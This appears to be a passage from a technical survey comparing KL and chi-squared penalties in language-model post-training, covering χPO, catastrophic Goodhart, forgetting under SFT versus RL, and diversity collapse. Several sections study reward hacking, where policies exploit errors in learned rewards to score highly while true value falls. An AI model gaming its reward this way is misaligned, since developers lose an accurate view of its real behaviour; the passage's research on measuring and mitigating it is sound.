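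One of their examples shows how the two penalties respond to a wrong reward. Suppose there are 1,000 preference pairs, and the base model gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time. Two other answers, one worth 1 and one worth 0, each have a base probability of 0.0005, and neither appears in the data. All remaining answers are worth 0. The learned reward may then confuse the two rare answers and give the worthless one a score of 1.

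At β = 0.05, the KL optimum under this wrong reward gives the worthless answer 96% of the probability. The safe answer falls from 50% to 4%, although nothing in the data is evidence against it. Huang and colleagues connect this to the common observation that DPO training often makes both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely. Under χPO's penalty at the same β, the worthless answer gets 0.5% and the safe answer 99.4%. With the best β, the KL penalty gives the safe answer about 94%, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no β works well for DPO.

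### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline. GPT-4o judged the comparisons. An epoch is one pass through the data. The ranges are standard errors over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
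| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one epoch, χPO and DPO perform about equally well. χPO's advantage appears when training runs longer or β is smaller. Part of this advantage follows from χPO's definition, which adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty and so restrains the model more at any given β. DPO with β above 0.05 might also have withstood longer training, but the table includes no such run. The results therefore show that χPO tolerates poor settings much better than DPO does, but not that its best model is better.

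### When reward errors have heavy tails

The χPO analysis assumes a bounded reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what a KL penalty can guarantee without that assumption. They write the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and ask how often extreme errors occur. The error's distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows.

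If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, they prove that for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average measured reward above that level and a KL from the base model below that limit. For example, a policy can raise the total probability of responses with rewards above a high threshold t to 10/t, which adds roughly 10 or more to the average reward. As t increases, the policy shifts less probability, but shifts it to responses with higher rewards.

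Suppose the base model's chance of exceeding t is t⁻³. The two divergences then respond in opposite ways as the threshold rises:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, base model | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

If the base model's chance of exceeding t were the light-tailed e⁻ᵗ, the KL would be about 10 at both thresholds, so the KL needed for the gain would never approach zero. When true value is light-tailed, a policy whose KL approaches zero has almost the same average true value as the base model. Its huge measured reward then comes entirely from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

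Chi-squared blocks this construction if the reward's standard deviation under the base model is finite. By the same inequality as before, the average reward can rise by at most that standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared gives no such protection when the reward's tails are so heavy that its standard deviation is infinite.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, although random token sequences gave a less clear result for one of the reward models. They then searched for text that would exploit that reward model. If a policy produced the best text they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL of 13. The problem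 cannot occur with bounded rewards, such as the 0-or-1 rewards of RLVR.

Light tails alone do not make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value is unbounded. In practice, value and error are probably not independent, since responses with large errors may be bad for related reasons. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards.

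### Chi-squared and reward hacking

A measured reward is useful if it tracks true value on ordinary behavior, even if it fails elsewhere. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore require the measured reward to correlate positively with the true reward under the base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the measured reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed tracks commuting time well under normal driving, but the correlation breaks down once a system optimizes speed alone.

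Chi-squared suits this definition because its multiplier u is linear in the measured reward. As long as no response has reached zero probability, u − 1 equals the measured reward minus its average, divided by 2β. The average true reward then changes by the covariance of the two rewards under the base model, divided by 2β, so a positive correlation guarantees an improvement.

Reverse KL's exponential multiplier offers no such guarantee. Suppose the base model gives three kinds of answer:

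| Answer | Base probability | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.799 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Good | 0.200 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

The average true reward starts at 0.44. At β = 0.05, it rises to 0.50 under a chi-squared penalty but falls to 0.04 under reverse KL, because the exploit comes to dominate the outputs. With the best β for each penalty, the average is 0.59 under chi-squared and 0.48 under reverse KL. Retuning β therefore prevents the drop under reverse KL, but chi-squared still does better.

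Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. They also changed the penalty to compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action, rather than the policies' choices in each situation. This matters when small changes in behavior lead to very different situations, but the two comparisons coincide if a chatbot's whole response is treated as a single action. Penalizing differences in these frequencies gave better true rewards in all four settings. When the penalty compared frequencies, chi-squared was usually less sensitive to the penalty's strength than KL and often reached a higher true reward. Kwa and colleagues note that their heavy-tail result applies to KL under either comparison.

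More recent theory asks how bad the true reward could be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation c with the measured reward, and train the policy against the worst one. Let g be the policy's gain in measured reward, in standard deviations under the base policy. They prove that its gain in true reward, in the same units, is at least

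c·g − √(1 − c²)·√(χ² − g²).

The last term penalizes only the part of the policy's change that the measured reward does not explain. When the multiplier is linear, χ² equals g², so this term vanishes and the guaranteed gain is c·g, which matches the covariance calculation. Laidlaw and colleagues' method penalizes all of χ², including the part that produces the gain. The worst-case method had better worst-case returns than theirs in five simulated environments. The guarantee holds only if the policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy, because the correlation provides no information about such behavior.

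### The cost to rare good answers

According to these arguments, a large increase in a rare response's probability is a warning sign, but a rare response may also be the best one. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and correct answers receive a reward of 1 while all others receive 0. At β = 0.05, the optimum under reverse KL is correct more than 99.9% of the time. Under χPO's penalty, correct answers become only about 18 times as common, so the model is right 0.18% of the time. Its pass@256 would be 37%, compared with 2.5% for the base model, but most users would never see a correct answer.

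A smaller β would let the correct answer's probability rise further. It would reach 50% at a β of about 0.11 under reverse KL and about 0.0002 under χPO's penalty. With β that small, an exploit with the same base probability and measured reward would also reach 50% under χPO's penalty, because this kind of penalty depends only on how far a response's probability has risen, not on why the response scores well.

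Whether to use the stronger penalty therefore depends on how far the developer can trust high rewards for unusual answers. With a fixed set of preference pairs, a one-in-10,000 answer will rarely appear in the data, and the guarantee for χPO is correspondingly weak for a policy that always gives it. The learned reward for such an answer is largely a guess, so caution is reasonable. A reliable proof checker, however, can confirm the same answer the first time the model produces it, and a penalty that then keeps the answer rare mostly wastes the discovery.

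## Why reverse KL may forget less

Fine-tuning a model on one task can damage its abilities on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 two groups found that reinforcement learning, which researchers usually associate with reverse KL, caused far less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimizes forward KL to its training data. This is surprising because forward KL is mass-covering, which might seem the best protection against forgetting. These results make the strongest case for mode-seeking training, but later experiments suggest that something other than the KL direction protected the old abilities.

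### Two comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The SFT models imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward and β = 0.05. In the table, "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. Both are in percentage points.

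| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. Their GRPO runs had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on earlier tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

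### The two-peak picture

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simulation. The ideal distribution has an old peak, which represents prior knowledge and holds 75% of the probability, and a new peak for the new task. A model with a single bell curve has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

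The result changed when the model had two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the curve near the old peak largely intact. Forward KL also took probability from the curve near the old peak to cover the new samples, which reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Reverse KL caused forgetting too when the spare curve started further from the new peak.

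However, this comparison changes the target as well as the direction of the KL. The forward-KL samples came only from the new peak, whereas Chen and colleagues define reverse KL relative to the optimal policy, which here contains both peaks. But one sentence in their paper describes both objectives as relative to the new peak.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, derive formulas that show how much the target matters. Suppose that the peaks do not overlap, the model already has their shapes right, and only the old peak's share w can change. Forward KL to the new peak alone is then −log(1 − w), which is lowest when the old peak is gone. Reverse KL to a target that gives the old peak a share a is

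w·log(w/a) + (1 − w)·log((1 − w)/(1 − a)),

which is lowest at w = a. The table applies the same calculation to both directions and both targets, with a = 0.75. "Kept" means w = 0.75, and "lost" means w = 0.

| Target | Forward KL, old peak kept | Forward KL, old peak lost | Reverse KL, old peak kept | Reverse KL, old peak lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New peak only | 1.39 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Both peaks | 0 | Infinite | 0 | 1.39 |

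Minimizing either direction of KL keeps the old peak if the target distribution includes it and removes it otherwise. In SFT on new data, the target is the distribution of that data, which omits the peak. The RLHF target, π₀·exp(r/β)/Z, includes it because the base model π₀ is one of its factors.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that reverse KL barely moves an old peak that is already correct. The pull on that peak comes only from samples that could belong to either peak, and the bound on this pull shrinks roughly as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. This factor is 0.011 at a distance of 6 and 0.000004 at 10. But if the peaks do not overlap at all, forward KL does not change the old peak's shape either.

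The picture also simplifies forgetting in language models, where old and new abilities usually involve different prompts. When a model trains on chemistry questions, neither method's objective includes a term for programming questions, but programming ability still changes because both tasks use the same parameters. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the usual penalty, which limits the KL on the current task, while the loss of earlier abilities depends on the KL on earlier tasks. In its experiments, vision-language models trained on a series of tasks showed catastrophic forgetting across reinforcement learning methods.

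### What the KL in RL's Razor measures

Chen and colleagues use KL to compare the trained model with the optimal policy for the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues instead compare the trained model with the base model. They find that KL(π₀‖π), measured on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting on other tasks. This is forward KL toward the base model, but they did not use it in training.

"RL's Razor" studied the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting most closely in a small image classifier that had learned to label both handwritten digits and clothing. The classifier was then fine-tuned only on digits, with any label of the right parity counted as correct, so "4" was an acceptable answer for an image of a 2. A quadratic curve in forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothing, compared with 93% for reverse KL, 80% for total variation and at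 most 58% for the measures of weight change. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

The digit task has many correct solutions, and some are much further from the base model than others. The base model had learned random labels of the right parity, so it should spread its correct answers roughly evenly over five labels. SFT that teaches it to answer "0" for every even digit gives a reverse KL about ln 5 (1.61) higher than the lowest an always-correct model could have. Reinforcement learning rewards all five labels equally, so the reward doesn't push the model toward "0". *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes a simple classifier theoretically and likewise shows that fitting the arbitrary style of correct demonstrations can disrupt earlier predictions.

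Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating the always-correct distribution closest to the base model and running SFT on labels sampled from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning, although it used ordinary forward-KL fitting. This result is strong evidence that the target distribution mattered more than the KL direction.

The KL rule is less reliable elsewhere. Across Chen and colleagues' smaller models, the correlation between the same KL and forgetting was only 0.52. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on MMLU, SFT on another model's answers produced a KL of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points. SFT on its own initial answers produced a lower KL, 3.0, but a larger drop, 14.0 points. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had almost identical drift by another measure, but their retention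 ratios were 0.83 and 0.95.

### Separating the penalty, the samples and the direction

Reinforcement learning and SFT differ in whether they use an explicit penalty, where their training samples come from, and which KL direction researchers assign to them. The penalty is the easiest to rule out as the reason for less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one, and when Chen and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient β to zero, the trade-off between gain and drop stayed about the same except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

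To test the role of the samples, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

- GRPO, which samples from the current model and learns from right and wrong answers
- 1–0 Reinforce, which samples from the current model and learns only from right answers
- SFT, which learns from a fixed set of right answers
- SimPO, which learns from fixed sets of right and wrong answers

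1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. On-policy data, meaning samples from the model being trained, therefore protected old abilities, while learning from mistakes did not. The samples don't have to come from the latest version of the model. Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused little or no forgetting when they regenerated the training answers at the start of each epoch.

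The same experiment shows why the KL direction is a poor explanation. For 1–0 Reinforce, let q be the current model with its wrong answers removed and a its accuracy. The gradient of the average reward is

Σ π·r·∇log π = a·Σ q·∇log π,

which is −a times the gradient of KL(q‖π) with q held fixed. Shenfeld and colleagues use this identity in their theory. Each step is thus a small forward-KL fit to the model's own correct answers, even though researchers describe the whole method as minimizing reverse KL. It differs from SFT in its data, which change as the model does.

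Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, this process ends at the always-correct model with the lowest KL(π‖π₀). One condition is that the model fits its filtered samples almost perfectly at each step, which ordinary gradient steps do not do. Suppose a base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and a wrong one 0.5, and training adjusts a separate score for each answer in many tiny steps. The likelier correct answer's score rises faster because the model samples it more often. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, that answer has gone from 4 times as likely as the other correct one to about 30 times. The KL from the base model is 0.76, not far above the minimum of 0.64 for that accuracy. On-policy training can therefore lose variety even when it stays close to the base model.

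One result does not fit the theory. Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers that the initial model had written. This trains toward the filtered base model, the always-correct model closest to the initial one. The trained models still forgot heavily, with a drop of 34.6 points for the smallest Llama model trained on MMLU. The cause might be overly aggressive training on a few fixed answers per prompt, since the target cannot explain the forgetting.

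### Gentler supervised fine-tuning

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tested whether the training settings were responsible. They reran some of Chen and colleagues' experiments with the learning rates from the released code, then lowered the learning rate and batch size for SFT. Each cell in the table gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points.

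| Setting | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate and found that the model learned too little. Joshi and colleagues lowered the learning rate but also used smaller batches, which allow more updates in the same number of epochs. Most of the forgetting disappeared, even though they didn't change the objective.

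The reruns do not fully overturn *RL's Razor*. GRPO still forgot less in the 1-billion-parameter model. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried similarly low learning rates and small batches, and reinforcement learning still did better. On-policy training may therefore keep some advantage, or at least be easier to tune.

Joshi and colleagues' other comparison supports this. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) trains a model on its own samples to match a copy of itself that can see a worked example. After training on bar exam questions with SDFT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 26.7 points on them and lost 5.4 elsewhere. With SFT, it gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. The original SDFT paper presents its objective as reverse KL, but its developers later clarified that their experiments used forward KL at each token. Reverse KL therefore cannot explain the method's resistance to forgetting in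 those experiments.

### Direct tests in distillation

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either model can write the training text, so researchers can vary the KL direction and the source of the samples separately. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied them separately with an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions.

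The learning rate had by far the largest effect on forgetting. At 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, regardless of KL direction or sample source. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, scores fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that reverse KL itself protects old abilities, though the students were small and the main tasks needed only short answers.

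The KL direction mattered more for learning the new task. Forward KL reached 71–73% accuracy in every configuration, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The gradients help explain the gap because, as in f-DPG, reverse KL's pull toward a token fades as the student's probability for it approaches zero, while forward KL's does not. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) suggests this may be why forward KL did better in its experiments when the teacher gave useful guidance only on early tokens.

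Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, got the opposite result on accuracy. In their mathematics experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, reverse KL beat forward KL by 2.45 points on average. Their learning rate was a twentieth of the lower rate Piskorz and colleagues used, which may have kept reverse KL stable. But forward KL gave the student more varied outputs and made it a better starting point for later reinforcement learning. In one comparison, a reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to 36% during GRPO, while a forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%. They did not measure forgetting.

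In one test by Piskorz and colleagues, reverse KL preserved old behavior, but only when the student trained on its own samples. The researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own samples mostly kept answering in English, while the other three combinations of KL direction and sample source switched almost completely to Spanish. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the teacher still found English continuations likely after English text, so the student could match the teacher's English peak without learning the Spanish one. This would be a drawback if the developer wanted the student to learn Spanish.

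### Fitting new data and rehearsing old behavior

This is consistent with the finding that DPH-RL's forward-KL loss preserved performance on untrained tasks, because DPH-RL applies forward KL to stored answers from the base model, whereas SFT applies it to data for the new task. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that mixing old samples into the training data prevents the old peak from disappearing. If a share λ of the data comes from the old peak, the forward-KL optimum gives that peak a share of exactly λ.

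Rehearsal also works well with a model's own outputs. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a series of tasks. With ordinary SFT, performance on earlier tasks fell by 13.93 points on the benchmark's measure of forgetting. Replaying the model's own answers to earlier tasks reduced the drop to 0.65 points with a 10% replay budget and 2.29 points with a 1% budget.

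Reverse KL can also need rehearsal, because a model that samples only its own outputs may rarely encounter an old peak that has become small. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggest drawing some of each batch from the old data and reweighting the samples so that the objective stays the same. If the old peak holds 1% of the model's probability and batches contain 64 samples, taking 10% of draws from the old data cuts the proportion of batches that miss the peak from about 53% to 0.06%.

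## Whether reverse KL causes the loss of diversity

The results on forgetting depended more on the target and the training samples than on the direction of the KL. The same may be true of lost diversity, for which many researchers blame reverse KL. The loss itself is well known. GX-Chen and colleagues and Kruszewski and colleagues both cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, a 2023 study by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, as early evidence that this kind of training makes outputs less varied. Observing the loss does not explain it, however. The common explanation has four steps:

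1. Training on a reward with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL from the model to a target distribution.
2. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so the model settles on a few peaks of the target.
3. The target itself is diverse.
4. The divergence therefore causes the loss, and a mass-covering divergence would prevent it.

Kruszewski and colleagues make this argument for RLVR. The equivalence in step 1 is exact only if β is positive and the training code follows the correct gradient. Many RLVR recipes set β to zero, which leaves no unique target, and GRPO's usual k3 loss has the gradient of forward KL at each token. The GRPO model that gave the same proof 16 times in the Lean experiment was trained with β = 0. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL is undefined in that case and that nothing in the objective protects diversity.

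### Whether large models are too limited to match the target

Mode-seeking describes which fits reverse KL favors when a model cannot match its target exactly. If an exact match is possible, dropping one of the target's peaks only worsens the model's score. Kruszewski and colleagues accordingly attribute the loss of diversity to the use of reverse KL "within a restricted parametric family", meaning a set of models that does not contain the target.

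Large language models can represent more than one solution, since base models already produce many. But they may be unable to keep all of them while eliminating every mistake, and how much this matters depends on β.

Suppose a base model is right half the time and has ten equally likely correct proofs. Fine-tuning could produce a model that always gives the same correct proof, or one that gives all ten equally often but still makes some mistakes. The repetitive model gets an extra penalty of about β·ln 10. At β = 0.1, it scores better on the standard objective only if the varied model is wrong more than about 29% of the time. At β = 0.001, that threshold falls to 0.23%. A small limitation in the model can therefore make reverse KL favor collapse when β is tiny, but not at β = 0.1, where GRPO kept its coverage in the Lean experiment.

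A model can also lose diversity during training even when the optimum is diverse. In the GPT-2 test where an exact match was possible, the model's outputs became less varied at first under reverse KL, but the variety later returned. Recovery is less likely without a KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* studied a one-layer transformer that learned to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL term, its outputs kept losing variety even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems.

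Sampling noise can explain this. As with 1–0 Reinforce in the previous section, each training step amounts to supervised training on the correct paths the model has just generated. Once every path is correct, the updates cancel on average, but individual batches still differ. A path that happens to be missing from several batches loses probability, which makes it more likely to be missing from the next one. GRPO avoids some of this drift because it compares each answer with the average for its group, so a group whose answers are all correct produces no update.

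### How concentrated the target already is

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the claim that the target is diverse. As explained earlier, the reverse-KL target turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability when β is small. If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times as likely under the target, so a perfectly trained model would in practice never produce the other.

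A forward-KL penalty also concentrates the target, though much less. The table shows how much probability the worse response keeps when there are only two possible responses.

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | About 4 × 10⁻⁴² % | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, neither penalty gives a multimodal target at β = 0.001. But a response with a probability of 0.5% has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples, so when measured by pass@k, the forward-KL target can still solve problems that the reverse-KL target cannot.

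Changing β does not reliably prevent the loss of diversity. In one of their examples, a common response has a reward of 0.75 and a response about 6.7 times rarer has a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at the reverse-KL optimum only when β is about 0.132. At β = 0.05 the rarer response is 22 times as likely as the common one, and at high β the common one is much more likely. When the rewards are equal, β has no effect on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities.

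Their simulations confirm that collapse can happen even when the model can represent any target distribution. They trained a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for each of 100 outcomes. At low β it collapsed onto the outcome with the highest reward, because that was the correct solution.

### Changing the reward to get a varied target

Since the target causes this kind of collapse, GX-Chen and colleagues change the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives rare good answers a bonus that offsets their low base probability. For each batch of answers, it works as follows:

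1. Set a threshold τ. Answers with a reward of at least τ count as good.
2. Choose as the anchor, z, the good answer with the highest base probability.
3. Replace the reward of each good answer y with r(z) + β·(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)).
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the reverse-KL target cancels π₀(y), so every good answer has the same target probability, π₀(z)·exp(r(z)/β)/Z. In the four-answer example from an earlier section, with β = 0.2335, the common and rare good answers would each have a probability of 48%, compared with 84% and 8% under the ordinary reverse-KL penalty. The required bonuses are often small. At β = 0.001, for example, an answer a million times rarer than the anchor needs only 0.014 more reward.

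However, MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, and several texts can express the same idea. If one proof idea has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first gets 99% of the probability that the target gives to correct proofs. MARA also removes the base model's influence on every answer above the threshold, so a rare response that exploits a flaw in the reward would become as likely as a common good one.

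In the simplest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to output 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run ended up giving only one number. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often, whether the penalty was reverse KL or forward KL.

This experiment is weaker evidence about the target than it seems. Because the rewards were equal, the ordinary target kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. GX-Chen and colleagues report that most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model favored. Any run that settled on 2 moved away from its target, so training must have caused at least some of the collapse. MARA's success doesn't prove that the target was responsible, because a bonus for the rarer answer would also counteract drift during training.

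They next trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts with a learned reward. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO. The held-out reward comes from a reward model not used in training. The ranges are standard errors.

| Model | Held-out reward | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
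| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

MARA did best on reward, n-gram diversity (variety in short word sequences) and the number of distinct answers. But there was little collapse to repair, since GRPO and RLOO gave nearly as many distinct answers as the base model and had higher n-gram diversity. Semantic diversity fell under every method, and MARA with reverse KL had the lowest score.

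GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for generating molecules in drug discovery. The average number of unique high-scoring molecules rose by 4% to 12% across four comparisons, though some of these increases were well within the variation between runs. The molecules were about as varied in structure as before. In the comparison with the most molecules, they formed 59 structurally distinct clusters with MARA and 67 without it.

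### What the two accounts disagree about

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the target distribution is sound and that diversity is lost when the model is fitted to it. This conflicts less with GX-Chen and colleagues' account than it appears to, because the two groups mostly consider different rewards. The exponential ratios that GX-Chen and colleagues describe require unequal rewards, such as scores from a learned reward model, while Kruszewski and colleagues study proofs that are either right or wrong. For right-or-wrong rewards, both groups derive the same target at small β, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed.

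They disagree about whether to call that target diverse. Suppose 99% of a base model's correct proofs use one method and 1% use another. The filtered target keeps both methods, and 256 samples from it have a 92% chance of including the rarer one. Kruszewski and colleagues regard this as preserving the base model's diversity, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues regard it as concentrating on one mode.

GX-Chen and colleagues calculate where perfect training would end, while Kruszewski and colleagues try to explain why real models end up elsewhere. On the Lean problems, the filtered target would solve every problem that the base model can solve at all, so it can't explain why plain GRPO solved fewer of them. Kruszewski and colleagues are therefore right that training is at fault there. But that run used β = 0, so its result doesn't show that reverse KL was the cause.

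When rewards are graded and β is small, GX-Chen and colleagues' account is enough by itself to explain the loss of diversity. A model that matched the target perfectly would still be repetitive, whichever divergence it was trained with.

### Whether maximizing expected reward is to blame

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the cause in the reward term itself. They analyze a model with a separate score for each outcome that climbs the gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps. For any two outcomes i and j, the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

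d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where the advantage a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. With equal rewards, the more common of two correct answers gets the larger update, as in the previous section's example of on-policy training. Its lead then grows, which makes its next update larger still.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. With 0-or-1 rewards, the ratio grows more slowly than that, because the advantage of a correct answer is one minus the model's accuracy and so shrinks as the model improves. In the previous section's example, the ratio between the two correct answers rose from 4 to about 30 by the time accuracy reached 99%. Continuing the calculation gives a ratio of about 93 at 99.9% accuracy and 290 at 99.99%. The ratio has no upper limit, but it only triples each time the error rate falls tenfold.

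The theorem also covers only the objective without a KL term. A KL penalty pulls the model back toward the base model's proportions and gives the objective a single optimum that includes both answers. Sinha and colleagues say the penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse, which fairly describes training with a small β.

One of their experiments isolates the feedback loop. A model moved through a grid toward either of two endpoints with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. When trained with GRPO, the model reached both endpoints early on but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite an entropy bonus.

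Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. In their analysis, training then converges to probabilities proportional to reward, so equally good outcomes become equally likely. In practice, the method estimates each probability from the outcome's frequency in a group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples reach outcome A, three reach outcome B, and both outcomes have a reward of 1, each A sample gets a scaled reward of 1.33 and each B sample gets 5.33, for a total of 16 per outcome.

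Sinha and colleagues tested the method, IPS-GRPO, on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the percentage of those answers that each trained model found. FlowRL is another method meant to make probabilities proportional to reward.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
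| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

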